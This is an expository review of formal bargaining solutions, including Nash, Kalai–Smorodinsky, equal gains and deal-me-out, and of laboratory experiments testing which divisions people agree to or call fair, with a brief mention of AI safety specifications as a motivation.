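# Which bargaining solutions do people accept as fair? The experimental evidence

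## What is a bargaining solution, and what would show that people accept one as fair?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with people who can all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. For example, an employer and a union both lose from a strike but want different wages. Since 1950, theorists have proposed formal rules, called bargaining solutions, that pick one agreement for every such situation. These rules often contradict one another, so since the 1970s experimenters have given people real money to divide and compared the rules with what people agree to and what they call fair. The results are also relevant to AI safety. A designer might want to compute a safety specification (a formal statement of which effects of an AI system on the world are acceptable) from the conflicting preferences of many people. The designer would need a rule for settling those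 conflicts, and it would help to know whether people would accept it.

### The bargaining problem and six solutions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a negotiation using S, the set of payoff pairs the parties can reach by agreeing, and d, the pair they receive if they fail to agree. The point d is called the disagreement point or fallback. The pair (S, d) is the bargaining problem, and a bargaining solution is a function that selects one point of S for each (S, d). Either party can bring about d by refusing to agree, but any other point requires the consent of both. Theorists usually assume that S is convex, which amounts to letting the parties toss a coin between two agreements and counting the average payoffs as a point in S.

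Suppose that A and B have 150 tokens to divide. Each token is worth 1 unit of money to A and 2 to B. Without an agreement, A gets 30 units and B gets 60. B may earn at most 180, so tokens beyond the first 90 are useless to B. (The example adds this cap to one of twelve situations that Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, put to participants in Paris and Tokyo, and replaces virtual hens with tokens.) Let x be A's payoff and y be B's. If they waste no tokens, then y = 300 − 2x, so B loses 2 units for each unit A gains, and the cap keeps x at 60 or more.

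The utilitarian solution is the outcome with the largest sum of payoffs. A token earns B twice as much as it earns A, so B gets tokens up to the cap, and the outcome is (60, 180).

The Nash solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the players' gains over the fallback, here (x − 30)(y − 60). Along the line y = 300 − 2x, that product equals 2(x − 30)(120 − x), which is largest halfway between 30 and 120, at x = 75. The Nash solution is therefore (75, 150).

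Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different rule, now called the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain. If B gets only its fallback of 60, A can have 120, a gain of 90. B can have at most the cap of 180, a gain of 120. Here the fraction is three fifths, so A gains 54 and B gains 72, and they end at (84, 132).

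Equal gains, which theorists call the egalitarian solution, gives both parties the same amount on top of their fallbacks. Here each gains 60, so the payoffs are (90, 120). Equal division ignores the fallbacks and makes the final payoffs equal at (100, 100), which requires giving A 100 tokens and B 50.

Deal-me-out divides equally unless that would leave one party below its fallback, in which case that party gets exactly its fallback and the other keeps the rest. With a fallback of 60, B has no reason to walk away from 100, so deal-me-out also gives (100, 100). If B's fallback is 120 instead, B would rather leave than take 100, so the rule gives (90, 120). The rationale is that a threat to leave should count only if somebody would carry it out. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, derived this from a model of strategic bargaining and contrasted it with the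 usual practice of treating every outside option as the disagreement point in the Nash formula.

In the table, x₀ and y₀ are A's and B's fallbacks, and X and Y are the most each could get while the other still receives its fallback.

| Solution | Formula, applied to efficient outcomes | B's fallback is 60 | B's fallback is 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | maximise x + y | (60, 180) | (60, 180) |
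| Nash | maximise (x − x₀)(y − y₀) | (75, 150) | (60, 180) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (x − x₀)/(X − x₀) = (y − y₀)/(Y − y₀) | (84, 132) | (70, 160) |
| Equal gains | x − x₀ = y − y₀ | (90, 120) | (70, 160) |
| Equal division | x = y | (100, 100) | (100, 100) |
| Deal-me-out | x = y, but nobody below the fallback | (100, 100) | (90, 120) |

The payoffs in these formulas are utilities, numbers that measure how much a person wants each outcome, including risky ones. The example uses money instead, as early experimenters did, and this can change the results considerably. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, considers a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the candidate wants high and the Union wants low. If both sides value the tariff in direct proportion, the Nash solution is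 a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the Nash tariff drops to 1/3 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky tariff to 0.38. Real negotiations may well work this way, but it is harder to see why the candidate should fairly get a worse deal only because it dislikes risk.

### The axioms

Theorists usually defend a solution by its properties rather than its formula. They list the properties that a good rule ought to have, called axioms, and work out which rules have them.

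Some axioms sound almost too weak to reject, but not every bargaining solution satisfies them. Efficiency means that no other available agreement would leave both parties better off. Symmetry means that if the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same. Individual rationality means that nobody accepts less than their fallback. Equal division violates individual rationality once B's fallback reaches 120. The utilitarian solution also violates it without the cap in the example, because the sum is then largest when B takes all 150 tokens and A, who could have had 30 by walking away, gets nothing.

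Scale invariance means that changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale does not change which agreement the rule selects. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, compare it to dividing a cake: nobody's slice should depend on whether one person weighs it in kilograms or pounds. The comparison is less convincing with money. Without the cap, if tokens are worth 1 to both parties and each has a fallback of 30 tokens, every rule that depends on more than the sum gives each party 75 tokens. If the value of B's tokens then doubles, the Nash solution still gives each party 75, so B receives twice as much money as A. Equal gains now gives A 90 tokens and B 60, and equal division gives A 100 and B 50. Anyone who thinks A has a complaint in the Nash case is comparing payoffs between people, which scale invariance rules out.

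The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions respond differently when the set of options changes. The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing options that were not chosen leaves the choice unchanged. Nash argued that if two people would call a bargain fair in a large set of options, they should be willing to agree not to look outside a smaller set that contains it. Without the cap on B's earnings, both solutions give (75, 150). The cap removes only options that give B more than 180, which neither solution had picked, so the Nash solution stays the same. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to (84, 132) because it gives B less when the most B could get falls.

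Kalai and Smorodinsky's replacement, individual monotonicity, requires that a party not lose when its possibilities expand and the other's best outcome stays the same. The Nash solution can violate this. Kapeller and Steinerberger draw two problems with the same fallback, in which the larger set contains the smaller one. The Nash payoffs go from (0.7, 0.7) in the smaller set to (0.8, 0.65) in the larger, so the second party gets less when there is more to bargain over. In a companion case where they widen the set in one direction, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stays at (0.7, 0.7).

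The following table combines the classification by Navarro and Veszteg with the properties that Kıbrıs gives for the utilitarian rule.

| Solution | Efficiency | Symmetry | Individual rationality | Scale invariance | Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Individual monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
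| Equal gains | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Equal division | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Deal-me-out | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Utilitarian | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no |

Navarro and Veszteg also examine midpoint domination. This property requires each party to get at least as much from the bargain as it would on average if a coin toss decided which of them could dictate the terms, provided the other kept its fallback. In the example, A must get at least 75 and B at least 120, so equal division fails because it gives B only 100. Of the six solutions, only Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky satisfy the property in every problem.

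Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The token example shows why. Scale invariance lets us measure A's gain in units of 45 and B's in units of 90. The fallback then becomes (0, 0), the point (75, 150) becomes (1, 1), and the efficient outcomes lie on the line where the two gains add up to 2. Without the cap, the possible outcomes form a triangle that is symmetric between A and B, so symmetry and efficiency require choosing (1, 1). With the cap, (1, 1) is still available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the same choice, which is (75, 150) in money. When the edge of S is curved, the argument is nearly the same, but we draw a symmetric figure around S that touches it at (1, 1).

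The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution starts with a smaller set of options and then extends the result to S. We measure each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain, so the solution of the example becomes (0.6, 0.6). We then shrink S to the figure with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). This figure is symmetric, so its solution must be (0.6, 0.6). Restoring the options we removed doesn't change either party's largest possible gain, so by monotonicity neither party may end up with less. Because (0.6, 0.6) is efficient in S, neither can get more unless the other gets less, so the solution for S is also (0.6, 0.6).

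An experiment can distinguish these rules only in problems where they select different agreements. An agreement on (75, 150) in the uncapped problem doesn't show whether Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky describes the bargainers better, because the two rules coincide there. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, calculated how far apart the rules can be when both fallbacks are 0 and each party's best outcome is 1. Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky differ by at most 0.37. In the capped token example they are 0.18 apart on the same scale, which is a small gap if agreements vary widely. The utilitarian solution can be 0.71 away from either. This happens when the two parties have almost equal prospects but one gets very slightly more utility from each unit. The utilitarian rule then gives that party almost everything, while the other two rules split nearly in half.

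### What counts as evidence of acceptance

Nash's founding paper is ambiguous about whether a bargaining solution is a theory of fairness. Nash assumed two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes, asked what each could expect to get, and then called the answer a fair bargain. His symmetry axiom expressed equal bargaining skill and did not mention equal merit or need. Kıbrıs separates two readings: a solution can describe how negotiations end, which one tests by watching negotiations, or it can prescribe an agreement, much as an arbitrator does, which one tests by asking whether the agreements are desirable. Whether people accept a rule as fair is a question between these two, and researchers have collected three kinds of evidence on it.

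One kind of evidence is agreements reached by people with a stake in the outcome. In a typical experiment, by Navarro and Veszteg, anonymous pairs had five minutes to divide 150 hens, could chat and send proposals in any order, and took home what they had bargained for. The great strength of this evidence is that people who want to appear fair have to pay for it. Its weakness is that an agreement doesn't show why people accepted it. Equal money splits are common in these experiments, for example, but people may agree to them for reasons other than thinking them fair.

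Power is the most obvious of them. When B's fallback rises from 60 to 120, the Nash formula predicts that B will collect 180 instead of 150, even though B has not worked harder or become needier. Making the last offer can also give one side power. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, let both sides make as many proposals as they liked so that neither would be in a strategically inferior position. Free-form bargaining like this removes the advantage of moving first or last, but not the advantage of a good fallback.

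A researcher who sees only the final agreements could easily mistake habit for moral opinion. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* describe a 1983 experiment in which Roth and Schoumaker tried to manipulate players' habits. Pairs of players divided the chances of winning a prize, which was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. Everyone played 25 games and believed that every opponent was human, but in two groups the first 15 opponents were computer programs. In one group, the experimenters set the programs so that the $40 player got used to about 20 per cent of the chances and the $10 player to about 80 per cent, which is worth about $8 to each. In the other group, both players got used to roughly half the chances. The players in each group then faced one another for the last ten games, and each could see how the opponent had fared in the final five games against a program. Prizes and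 rules were the same in both groups, so if the groups settle differently in those last games, the difference comes from what the players have learned to expect.

Time pressure may also lead people to accept a division they don't consider fair. In 1988, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker documented a deadline effect, in which many agreements come just before time runs out. Suppose B thinks 132 is the fair payoff, but A offers 100 with ten seconds left. B would get only 60 by refusing, so B will probably accept, and the data will include one more equal division. The same thing could have happened in the Paris and Tokyo sessions, which had a five-minute limit.

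Two simpler games recur in this literature because they separate some of these motives. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A generous proposal may therefore come from a sense of fairness or from fear of refusal. In the dictator game, the other person cannot refuse, which removes that fear, though the person who decides still keeps less by giving more.

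Impartial spectators, who judge or decide a division between others and have no stake in it, provide another kind of evidence. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) argue that a theory of distributive justice must be tested against evidence like any other theory, and that the evidence consists of the ethical judgments disinterested people make on reflection. Bargaining power and deadlines don't affect a spectator. But a spectator also gives up no money by choosing a noble answer, and may be reacting to the wording of a hypothetical story. Someone may well call a division fair as a spectator and oppose it when their own money is at stake.

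The remaining kind of evidence comes from asking professional negotiators, such as delegates to international climate talks, which principles of division they endorse. They have experience with real stakes and have to defend a principle in front of opponents, so their answers give some indication of which principles hold up in practice. But they also know which principle favours their own side, so an endorsement is most informative when it goes against the negotiator's own interest.

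### Why acceptance does not make a rule just

Even if all three kinds of evidence pointed to the same rule, that would not show that the rule is just. Yaari and Bar-Hillel report the philosopher John Rawls's objection that bargaining theories of justice lack a status quo "acceptable from a moral point of view". If B's fallback of 120 came from an old theft, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, equal-gains and deal-me-out solutions would all give B part of the proceeds, and A might accept the result because the alternative is worse.

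Choosing a fairer starting point does not remove the objection either, since there are several candidates. Yaari and Bar-Hillel consider bargaining from nothing, where both parties get zero if they fail to agree, and bargaining from an equal split of the goods. In the token example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives B 112.5 if the parties start from nothing, 132 with the original fallbacks, and 150 if they start from 75 tokens each. The formula is the same in all three cases, and most of the moral argument is about the starting point, which the formula does not determine.

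A related difficulty is that every solution here takes only (S, d) as input. Kıbrıs points out that two negotiations with the same payoffs and fallbacks get the same answer, however else they differ, and some theorists count this against the whole approach. The formulas have no input for whether B needs the tokens for medicine or whether A made them. People may accept a rule in a laboratory where such facts are absent and reject it where they matter.

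The experiments are still relevant to ethics. Yaari and Bar-Hillel borrow from Rawls the idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we revise our principles or our judgments until the two fit. In that process, observed judgments can count heavily against a rule, especially one that nearly everyone finds repugnant. But a theory can also be kept despite conflicting with some of people's judgments, so a majority verdict in an experiment is one consideration and cannot settle whether a rule is fair.

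## Which formal solution comes closest to the agreements people reach?

People who bargain over money in a laboratory most often agree on equal payoffs, so equal division matches more agreements than any other formal solution. This holds mainly when neither party would earn more by walking away than an equal split would give them. When one party would, agreements vary widely, and deal-me-out comes closest on average, though few pairs agree on exactly the division it predicts. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, which theorists use most, do worse than deal-me-out on both average closeness and exact matches.

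### Dividing a dollar face to face

Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-person bargaining*, ran an early test of the axioms with 60 male undergraduates. They seated the students in pairs across a table and offered each pair money if the two could agree how to divide it. A pair that failed to agree got nothing from the bargaining. Ten pairs bargained under each of three sets of rules. The table gives the payoffs in cents, with player I's listed first.

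| Rules | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal division | Agreed by all ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar, no limits | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One dollar, but player I may get at most 60 cents | 50–50 | 37.5–62.5 | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| 60 chips, worth 2 cents each to player I and 1 cent to player II | 60–30 | 60–30 | 40–40 | 40–40 |

With the cap, player I can get at most 60 cents and player II at most a dollar, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the dollar in the ratio 3 to 5. With the chips, scale invariance requires the division the players would choose if the chips were worth the same to both, which is 30 each. Every pair instead gave player I 20 chips and player II 40, which earned them 80 cents between them. The utilitarian solution, which gives player I all 60 chips, would have earned them $1.20.

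Nobody deviated in any condition, which is very unusual in experiments with people. But ten identical agreements from only ten pairs are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with about a quarter of all such pairs choosing something else.

Nydegger and Owen took the capped condition as support for independence of irrelevant alternatives, because the cap removed only options that the uncapped pairs had not chosen. But pairs who split money in half out of habit would also agree on 50–50 with or without the cap, and may never think about the options it removed. The result does count against Kalai–Smorodinsky as a description of behaviour, since no pair moved a cent towards 37.5. Testing independence requires a problem in which the equal split is not the obvious answer.

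Galeotti and colleagues gave such problems to 112 participants in Norwich, who bargained in pairs over lists of two or three fixed contracts. In many of the lists, the equal contract paid less in total than an unequal one, and in some situations more than half the pairs settled on an unequal contract. Suppose a list contains an equal contract, one that favours player 1 and one that favours player 2. If independence holds, removing one of the unequal contracts should not reduce the number of pairs who choose the equal one. In most comparisons, however, fewer pairs chose the equal contract when there was only one unequal alternative. Galeotti and colleagues attribute this to the appeal of compromise. In their account, an equal contract looks like a middle way between two opposed demands, and it loses that appeal when only one demand is left.

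The chip result has a different weakness, because the experiment measured gains in cents rather than utilities. Nydegger (1977), in *Independent utility scaling and the nash bargaining model*, repeated the experiment with a new method that scaled each player's utility independently, which seems to have largely stopped the players from comparing their gains. Scale invariance then appeared to hold. When he added irrelevant alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky monotonicity axiom described the bargaining as well as the Nash model did. So two of the main conclusions from 1974 may well depend on players being able to compare their gains easily when they divide cash.

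### Twelve rounds of bargaining in Paris and Tokyo

Navarro and Veszteg collected far more agreements, and their participants bargained anonymously through computers, which removed the social pressure of bargaining face to face. The 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo each owned an imaginary chicken farm and sold eggs for one euro cent or one yen each. In every round, a participant and a new partner had 150 hens to divide. Each farm's hens laid either one or two eggs, and some farms paid a 66 per cent tax on egg income above a limit. If bargaining failed, each farm received a fixed number of hens. Both partners knew all of this about both farms, and an on-screen calculator showed what any division would pay each of them. Each session had twelve rounds with different bargaining problems, except for two Tokyo sessions that stopped after ten.

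Pairs reached an agreement 86 per cent of the time, slightly more often in Tokyo (88 per cent) than in Paris (84 per cent). The average agreement took two and a half minutes. Fewer agreements came in the last 30 seconds than in any earlier half-minute, so the five-minute limit probably didn't push many people into divisions they disliked.

The next table gives the verdicts on the seven axioms that Navarro and Veszteg examined.

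| Axiom | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | supported | 99% of agreements divided all 150 hens |
| Symmetry | supported | 94 of 105 pairs agreed on equal numbers of hens in the one symmetric round |
| Scale invariance | rejected | farmers with more productive hens received fewer of them |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | supported | taxes on income that nobody had been earning made little difference |
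| Individual monotonicity | supported | taxes that put the usual agreement out of reach hurt the taxed party and helped the other |
| Individual rationality | mixed | 85% of agreements overall, but under half in two rounds |
| Midpoint domination | fails as a general rule | 89% of agreements overall, but 33% in one round |

The efficiency figure leaves out the pairs that failed to agree. Those pairs also wasted money, because every round offered divisions that both people would have preferred to their fallbacks. If we include them, about 85 per cent of pairs reached an efficient outcome.

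The clearest evidence against scale invariance comes from the first two rounds, which reproduce the uncapped token example from the previous section. Each hen laid one egg in round 1, but B's hens laid two each in round 2. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each party 75 hens in both rounds, but only 15 of the 92 agreements in round 2 did so. In 59 of them, A got 100 hens and B got 50, so each received 100 eggs. Across all rounds, an extra egg per hen reduced a participant's share by about 16 hens.

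Agreements also violated midpoint domination most often in round 2. Navarro and Veszteg counted an agreement as satisfying this axiom if both parties received at least half of the most they could have earned. When fallbacks are above zero, this is easier to satisfy than the coin-toss requirement described in the previous section. Under the coin-toss requirement, only the 75–75 division would pass in round 2, and the success rate would drop from 33 to 16 per cent.

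The support for independence of irrelevant alternatives is weaker than the table suggests. Round 12 repeated round 1 with a tax on everything A earned above 75. The tax moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to 66 hens for A and 84 for B, but 80 of the 86 agreements stayed at 75 each and none moved to 66–84. This is essentially the capped dollar problem again, and equal division could also explain the result here. In several other taxed rounds, the most common agreement was equal money, which the tax didn't affect. Equal division satisfies both independence and individual monotonicity, so people who aim for equal payoffs will appear to respect both axioms even if they would reject them in other problems.

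### When equality costs one party its fallback

In five of the twelve rounds, one party's fallback was worth more than an equal share. In Paris and Tokyo, 15 per cent of all agreements gave a party less than its fallback. Theorists usually assume that a party will refuse an equal split if its fallback is worth more. Kalai and Smorodinsky excluded all outcomes below a fallback, arguing that two players could not possibly both agree to one.

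The table lists the five rounds in the order people played them. Payoffs are in money. The fourth column shows how much of its fallback the stronger party gives up by accepting an equal split.

| Round | Fallbacks of A and B | Equal division pays each | Loss to the stronger party | Agreements on equal division | Agreements with nobody below the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 and 120 | 100 | 17% | 44% | 47% |
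| 4 | 180 and 30 | 100 | 44% | 24% | 48% |
| 7 | 180 and 30 | 100 | 44% | 14% | 63% |
| 8 | 30 and 180 | 68 | 62% | 0% | 82% |
| 11 | 90 and 30 | 75 | 17% | 18% | 79% |

In over half of the agreements that left somebody below their fallback, the weaker party opened by proposing equal money and then refused to accept less. The stronger party agreed, even though they could have collected more by clicking a button to quit. These agreements were also much more equal than the ones that gave both parties at least their fallback, so Navarro and Veszteg conclude that some people will give up money for equality as long as the amount is fairly small. Nobody did so when it meant giving up 62 per cent of the fallback.

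Another possible explanation is that people learned. Every session played the rounds in the same order, and agreements below the fallback were much more common in rounds 3 and 4 than in rounds 8 and 11. The price of equality can't fully explain this, because it was 17 per cent in both round 3 and round 11, yet 44 per cent of agreements were equal in round 3 and only 18 per cent in round 11. The two rounds also differed in other ways (everyone's hens laid one egg in round 11), so this comparison doesn't prove that experience made the difference. Shuffling the order of the rounds could have separated the two explanations.

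Weaker parties also gave up money by insisting on equality, but unlike the stronger parties who settled for less, they didn't get an equal outcome. In four of these five rounds, more than a fifth of pairs failed to agree, compared with about one in seven overall. In 64 per cent of all failed pairs, the party with the smaller fallback refused to earn less than the partner, even when the partner's first offer was better than that fallback.

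### The ranking of the solutions

Navarro and Veszteg ranked six solutions by how often pairs agreed on exactly the division each one predicts and by how far agreements were from it on average. They left out the utilitarian solution and included a rule that divides the money in proportion to the fallbacks. Distances are straight-line distances in hens, counting both parties' holdings, so moving ten hens from one farm to the other is a distance of about 14.

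| Solution | Agreements that match exactly | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 45.5% | 20.55 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.73 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.29 |
| Equal gains | 24.4% | 15.17 |
| Proportional to fallbacks | 19.3% | 22.96 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.29 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because the solutions often coincide. In round 1, for example, all six give 75–75, so the 90 pairs who agreed on that split count as successes for each solution.

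Equal division ranks differently in the two columns because it does very well in some problems and very badly in others. In the seven rounds where an equal split left neither party below its fallback, equal division and deal-me-out made the same prediction, which matched 61 per cent of agreements. In the other five rounds, no formula predicted much. Equal division matched 20 per cent of agreements, deal-me-out 14 per cent, equal gains 12 per cent, Nash 11 per cent and Kalai–Smorodinsky 4 per cent. Deal-me-out does best on distance because its prediction lies between an equal split and the agreements that gave the stronger party a good deal more than its fallback, so its errors are seldom large.

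Equal division has a poor average largely because of round 8, where it required A to receive 116 of the 150 hens and agreements were typically more than 50 hens away from that. Without that round, its average distance falls to about 15.5, better than Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, while deal-me-out stays first at about 10.9. The middle of the ranking therefore depends on which problems the experimenters included, and Navarro and Veszteg acknowledge that their twelve problems are not a balanced sample.

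Deal-me-out's first place looks more secure. In 2018, Navarro and Veszteg ran further sessions in which 84 new participants divided tokens with changing exchange rates, without any story about hens or taxes. Deal-me-out again had the smallest average distance from the agreements by a clear margin, and it and equal division again matched the most agreements exactly.

### Nash against Kalai–Smorodinsky

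In the seven taxed rounds, where the two classic solutions recommend different divisions, pairs agreed on the Nash division 162 times out of 612 and on the Kalai–Smorodinsky division only 4 times. Of the Nash agreements, 80 came from round 12, where the Nash division is also the equal split. Without that round, the count is 82 to 4 out of 526.

The experiment's design contributed to the Nash solution's large apparent lead. Navarro and Veszteg set each tax to begin exactly at the income that the Nash solution gives the taxed farmer, so someone who wanted to avoid the tax would stop at the Nash division even without knowing the solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave divisions that people seldom propose, such as 78–72 and 66–84. The two solutions tie on average distance, which gives credit for near misses.

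The results of older experiments conflict. *A paradigm for bargaining and a test of two bargaining models* (Heckathorn, 1978) used a procedure designed to control the influence of equity on bargaining, and its results strongly favoured Kalai–Smorodinsky over Nash. Together with Nydegger's replication, this suggests that Kalai–Smorodinsky describes people's agreements better than Nash when considerations of equity are removed. Those considerations are usually present in ordinary bargaining, so the finding is of limited help in predicting it.

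In *'Solving' the Bargaining Problem*, Schellenberg (1990) had pairs of students negotiate over how to play a simple game in which each had two moves. He chose the payoffs so that Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and a rule by Felsenthal and Diskin predicted different results. Felsenthal and Diskin's rule measures gains from the worst efficient agreement a party might have to accept instead of from the fallback. In the first experiment, pairs negotiated and then played the game ten times in a row. Nearly every pair found a solution and kept to it, but the solutions differed between pairs and no model predicted them well. When Schellenberg had them play once and allowed side payments, most pairs chose exactly what Felsenthal and Diskin's rule predicts. This difference between formats is a good reason to distrust a ranking that comes from only one. Schellenberg abandoned the formulas and described agreements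 by how prominent, efficient and equitable they were.

A more recent comparison agrees better with the Paris and Tokyo results. In *Experimental Comparative Study of Duopoly and Bilateral Monopoly*, Kalinowski (2009) had people negotiate in two kinds of market, one with two competing firms and one with a single seller and a single buyer. The results supported his predictions that participants would reach efficient agreements and divide the profits by the equal-gains solution rather than the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

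### Kalai's other solution

Ehud Kalai's name is on two different rules, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for the other. Two years after the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in 1977, Kalai proposed what economists call the proportional solution, which fixes the ratio between the two gains in advance and ignores what anybody could have hoped for. If the ratio is one to one, the proportional solution is simply equal gains. (The rule in the ranking above that divides money in proportion to the fallbacks is different from both.)

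In *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025) compared the Nash and proportional solutions in a trading experiment. They did so because economists use both in models of money, where the choice between them affects estimates of how much harm inflation does. A buyer and a seller had two minutes to agree on a quantity q of a good and a payment of y tokens. They could send offers but no messages. The buyer gained u(q) − y, where u(q) is the good's value to the buyer, and the seller gained y − c(q), where c(q) is the cost of producing it. The largest possible total gain was 103 points, at q = 4. If they didn't agree, both got nothing.

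The experimenters varied how many tokens the buyer had. With 315 tokens, the buyer could pay for four units, and both solutions divide the gain of 103 equally. With 60 or 30 tokens, the buyer could not afford the best quantity, and the two solutions make different predictions. The table compares the predictions with the average results from the 2023 version of the paper, in which 150 students at the University of California, Irvine played 30 rounds each.

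| Buyer's tokens | Buyer's gain under Nash | Buyer's gain under the proportional solution | Buyer's actual gain | Seller's actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 | 51.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| 60 | 58.2 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| 30 | 54.4 | 26.0 | 28.1 | 25.1 |

Under the Nash solution, a buyer with 30 tokens does better than a buyer with 315, which may seem absurd. The reason is that a poor buyer hands over every token, so the only thing left to settle is how much the seller produces. Below four units, one more unit is worth more to the buyer than it costs the seller. Let u′ and c′ be the value and the cost of that extra unit. The product of the two gains is largest when

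(buyer's gain) / (seller's gain) = u′ / c′,

and this ratio is greater than 1 whenever q is below 4. With 30 tokens, the buyer should get about three quarters of the total gain. In the experiment the buyer got 52 per cent, and buyers' gains fell steadily as their budgets shrank, as the proportional solution predicts.

Duffy and colleagues did not test Kalai–Smorodinsky, because it responds to the buyer's budget in much the same way as Nash does, but we can calculate its prediction from their value and cost functions. With 30 tokens, the buyer could gain at most about 94 and the seller about 29, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives roughly 57 to the buyer and 18 to the seller. The actual gains of 28 and 25 are about as far from this as they are from Nash, so the experiment counts against Kalai–Smorodinsky.

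The general form of the Nash solution, which allows one side to have more bargaining power, could fit these results only if the buyer's share of the power fell from 0.5 with 315 tokens to 0.31 with 60 and 0.15 with 30. Nothing in the theory implies that a smaller budget should have this effect, and the solution predicts very little if the share can be adjusted after seeing each result.

The experiment cannot show which egalitarian rule the students were following. Both fallbacks were zero, so equal gains, equal division and deal-me-out all give the same trade. Buyers and sellers both opened with offers that favoured themselves, then made concessions. In the first round, opening offers from both sides were more generous to buyers with small budgets, as the Nash solution predicts, but these offers moved towards equality as the students gained experience. Duffy and colleagues infer that the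 equal outcome need not come from a desire for fairness and could also result from each person pushing for more.

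## How does what bargainers know about each other change the split?

Most of the experiments so far measured payoffs in money, but the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions apply to utilities. Forty cents may matter more to one person than to another, so two people who split money equally may be splitting utility unequally, and their agreement could still be the Nash solution. According to the lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, this is why the early tests did not persuade game theorists. Nash's theory treats every difference between people as a difference in utility, but the experimenters had assumed that everyone had the same utility function.

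This objection could reconcile the Nash solution with Nydegger and Owen's chip condition, where every pair agreed on 40 cents each, only through an odd coincidence. If both players have the same utility function, moving one chip from player II to player I raises player I's utility by about twice as much as it lowers player II's, because player I gains 2 cents and player II loses 1. Both started with the same utility, so the product of their gains goes up, and 40–40 wasn't the Nash solution. It could be the Nash solution only if, in all ten pairs, an extra cent raised player I's utility by half the proportion that it raised player II's.

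Still, if researchers can choose utility functions after seeing an agreement, they can make almost any agreement fit a bargaining solution. For a convincing test, the experimenter must know the bargainers' utilities in advance.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided the problem by having people bargain over chances of winning a prize. Their method, the binary lottery game, relies on how economists define utility for risky outcomes. Economists give a person's best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0. To find the utility of an outcome in between, they compare it with a gamble that gives the best outcome or else the worst. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome at which the person finds the two equally good. For example, if the outcomes run from nothing to $10 and someone is indifferent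 between $4 for certain and a 55 per cent chance of $10, $4 has a utility of 0.55 for that person.

Measuring these numbers for every participant would be slow and unreliable. The binary lottery game makes it unnecessary:

1. Each player has a large prize and a small prize, which may differ from the other player's prizes.
2. The two players have 100 lottery tickets to divide between them. Each ticket gives its holder a one per cent chance of winning their own large prize.
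3. A player who gets 40 tickets therefore has a 40 per cent chance of the large prize, and otherwise receives the small one.
4. If the players don't agree before time runs out, both receive their small prizes.

Each player has only two possible outcomes, with utilities of 1 and 0 by definition. Forty tickets therefore have a utility of 0.4 whether the player avoids risk or seeks it. The set of possible agreements is a triangle that is symmetric between the players, so every efficient and symmetric solution gives each player 50 tickets.

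The size of the prizes doesn't enter this calculation. Tripling one player's prize only changes the unit of that player's utility scale, which under scale invariance should not affect the agreement. Whether the players know each other's prizes shouldn't matter either, because that knowledge changes neither the possible utilities nor the fallback.

The method still assumes that people treat chances linearly, but many people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, points out that people who prefer a higher chance of more money will want more tickets, but that preference alone doesn't give 40 tickets a utility of exactly 0.4. I don't think this weakens the test much, though.

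If both players distort chances in the same way, the problem is still symmetric, so the prediction is still 50–50. Such distortion also doesn't explain why the agreement changes when players learn each other's prizes.

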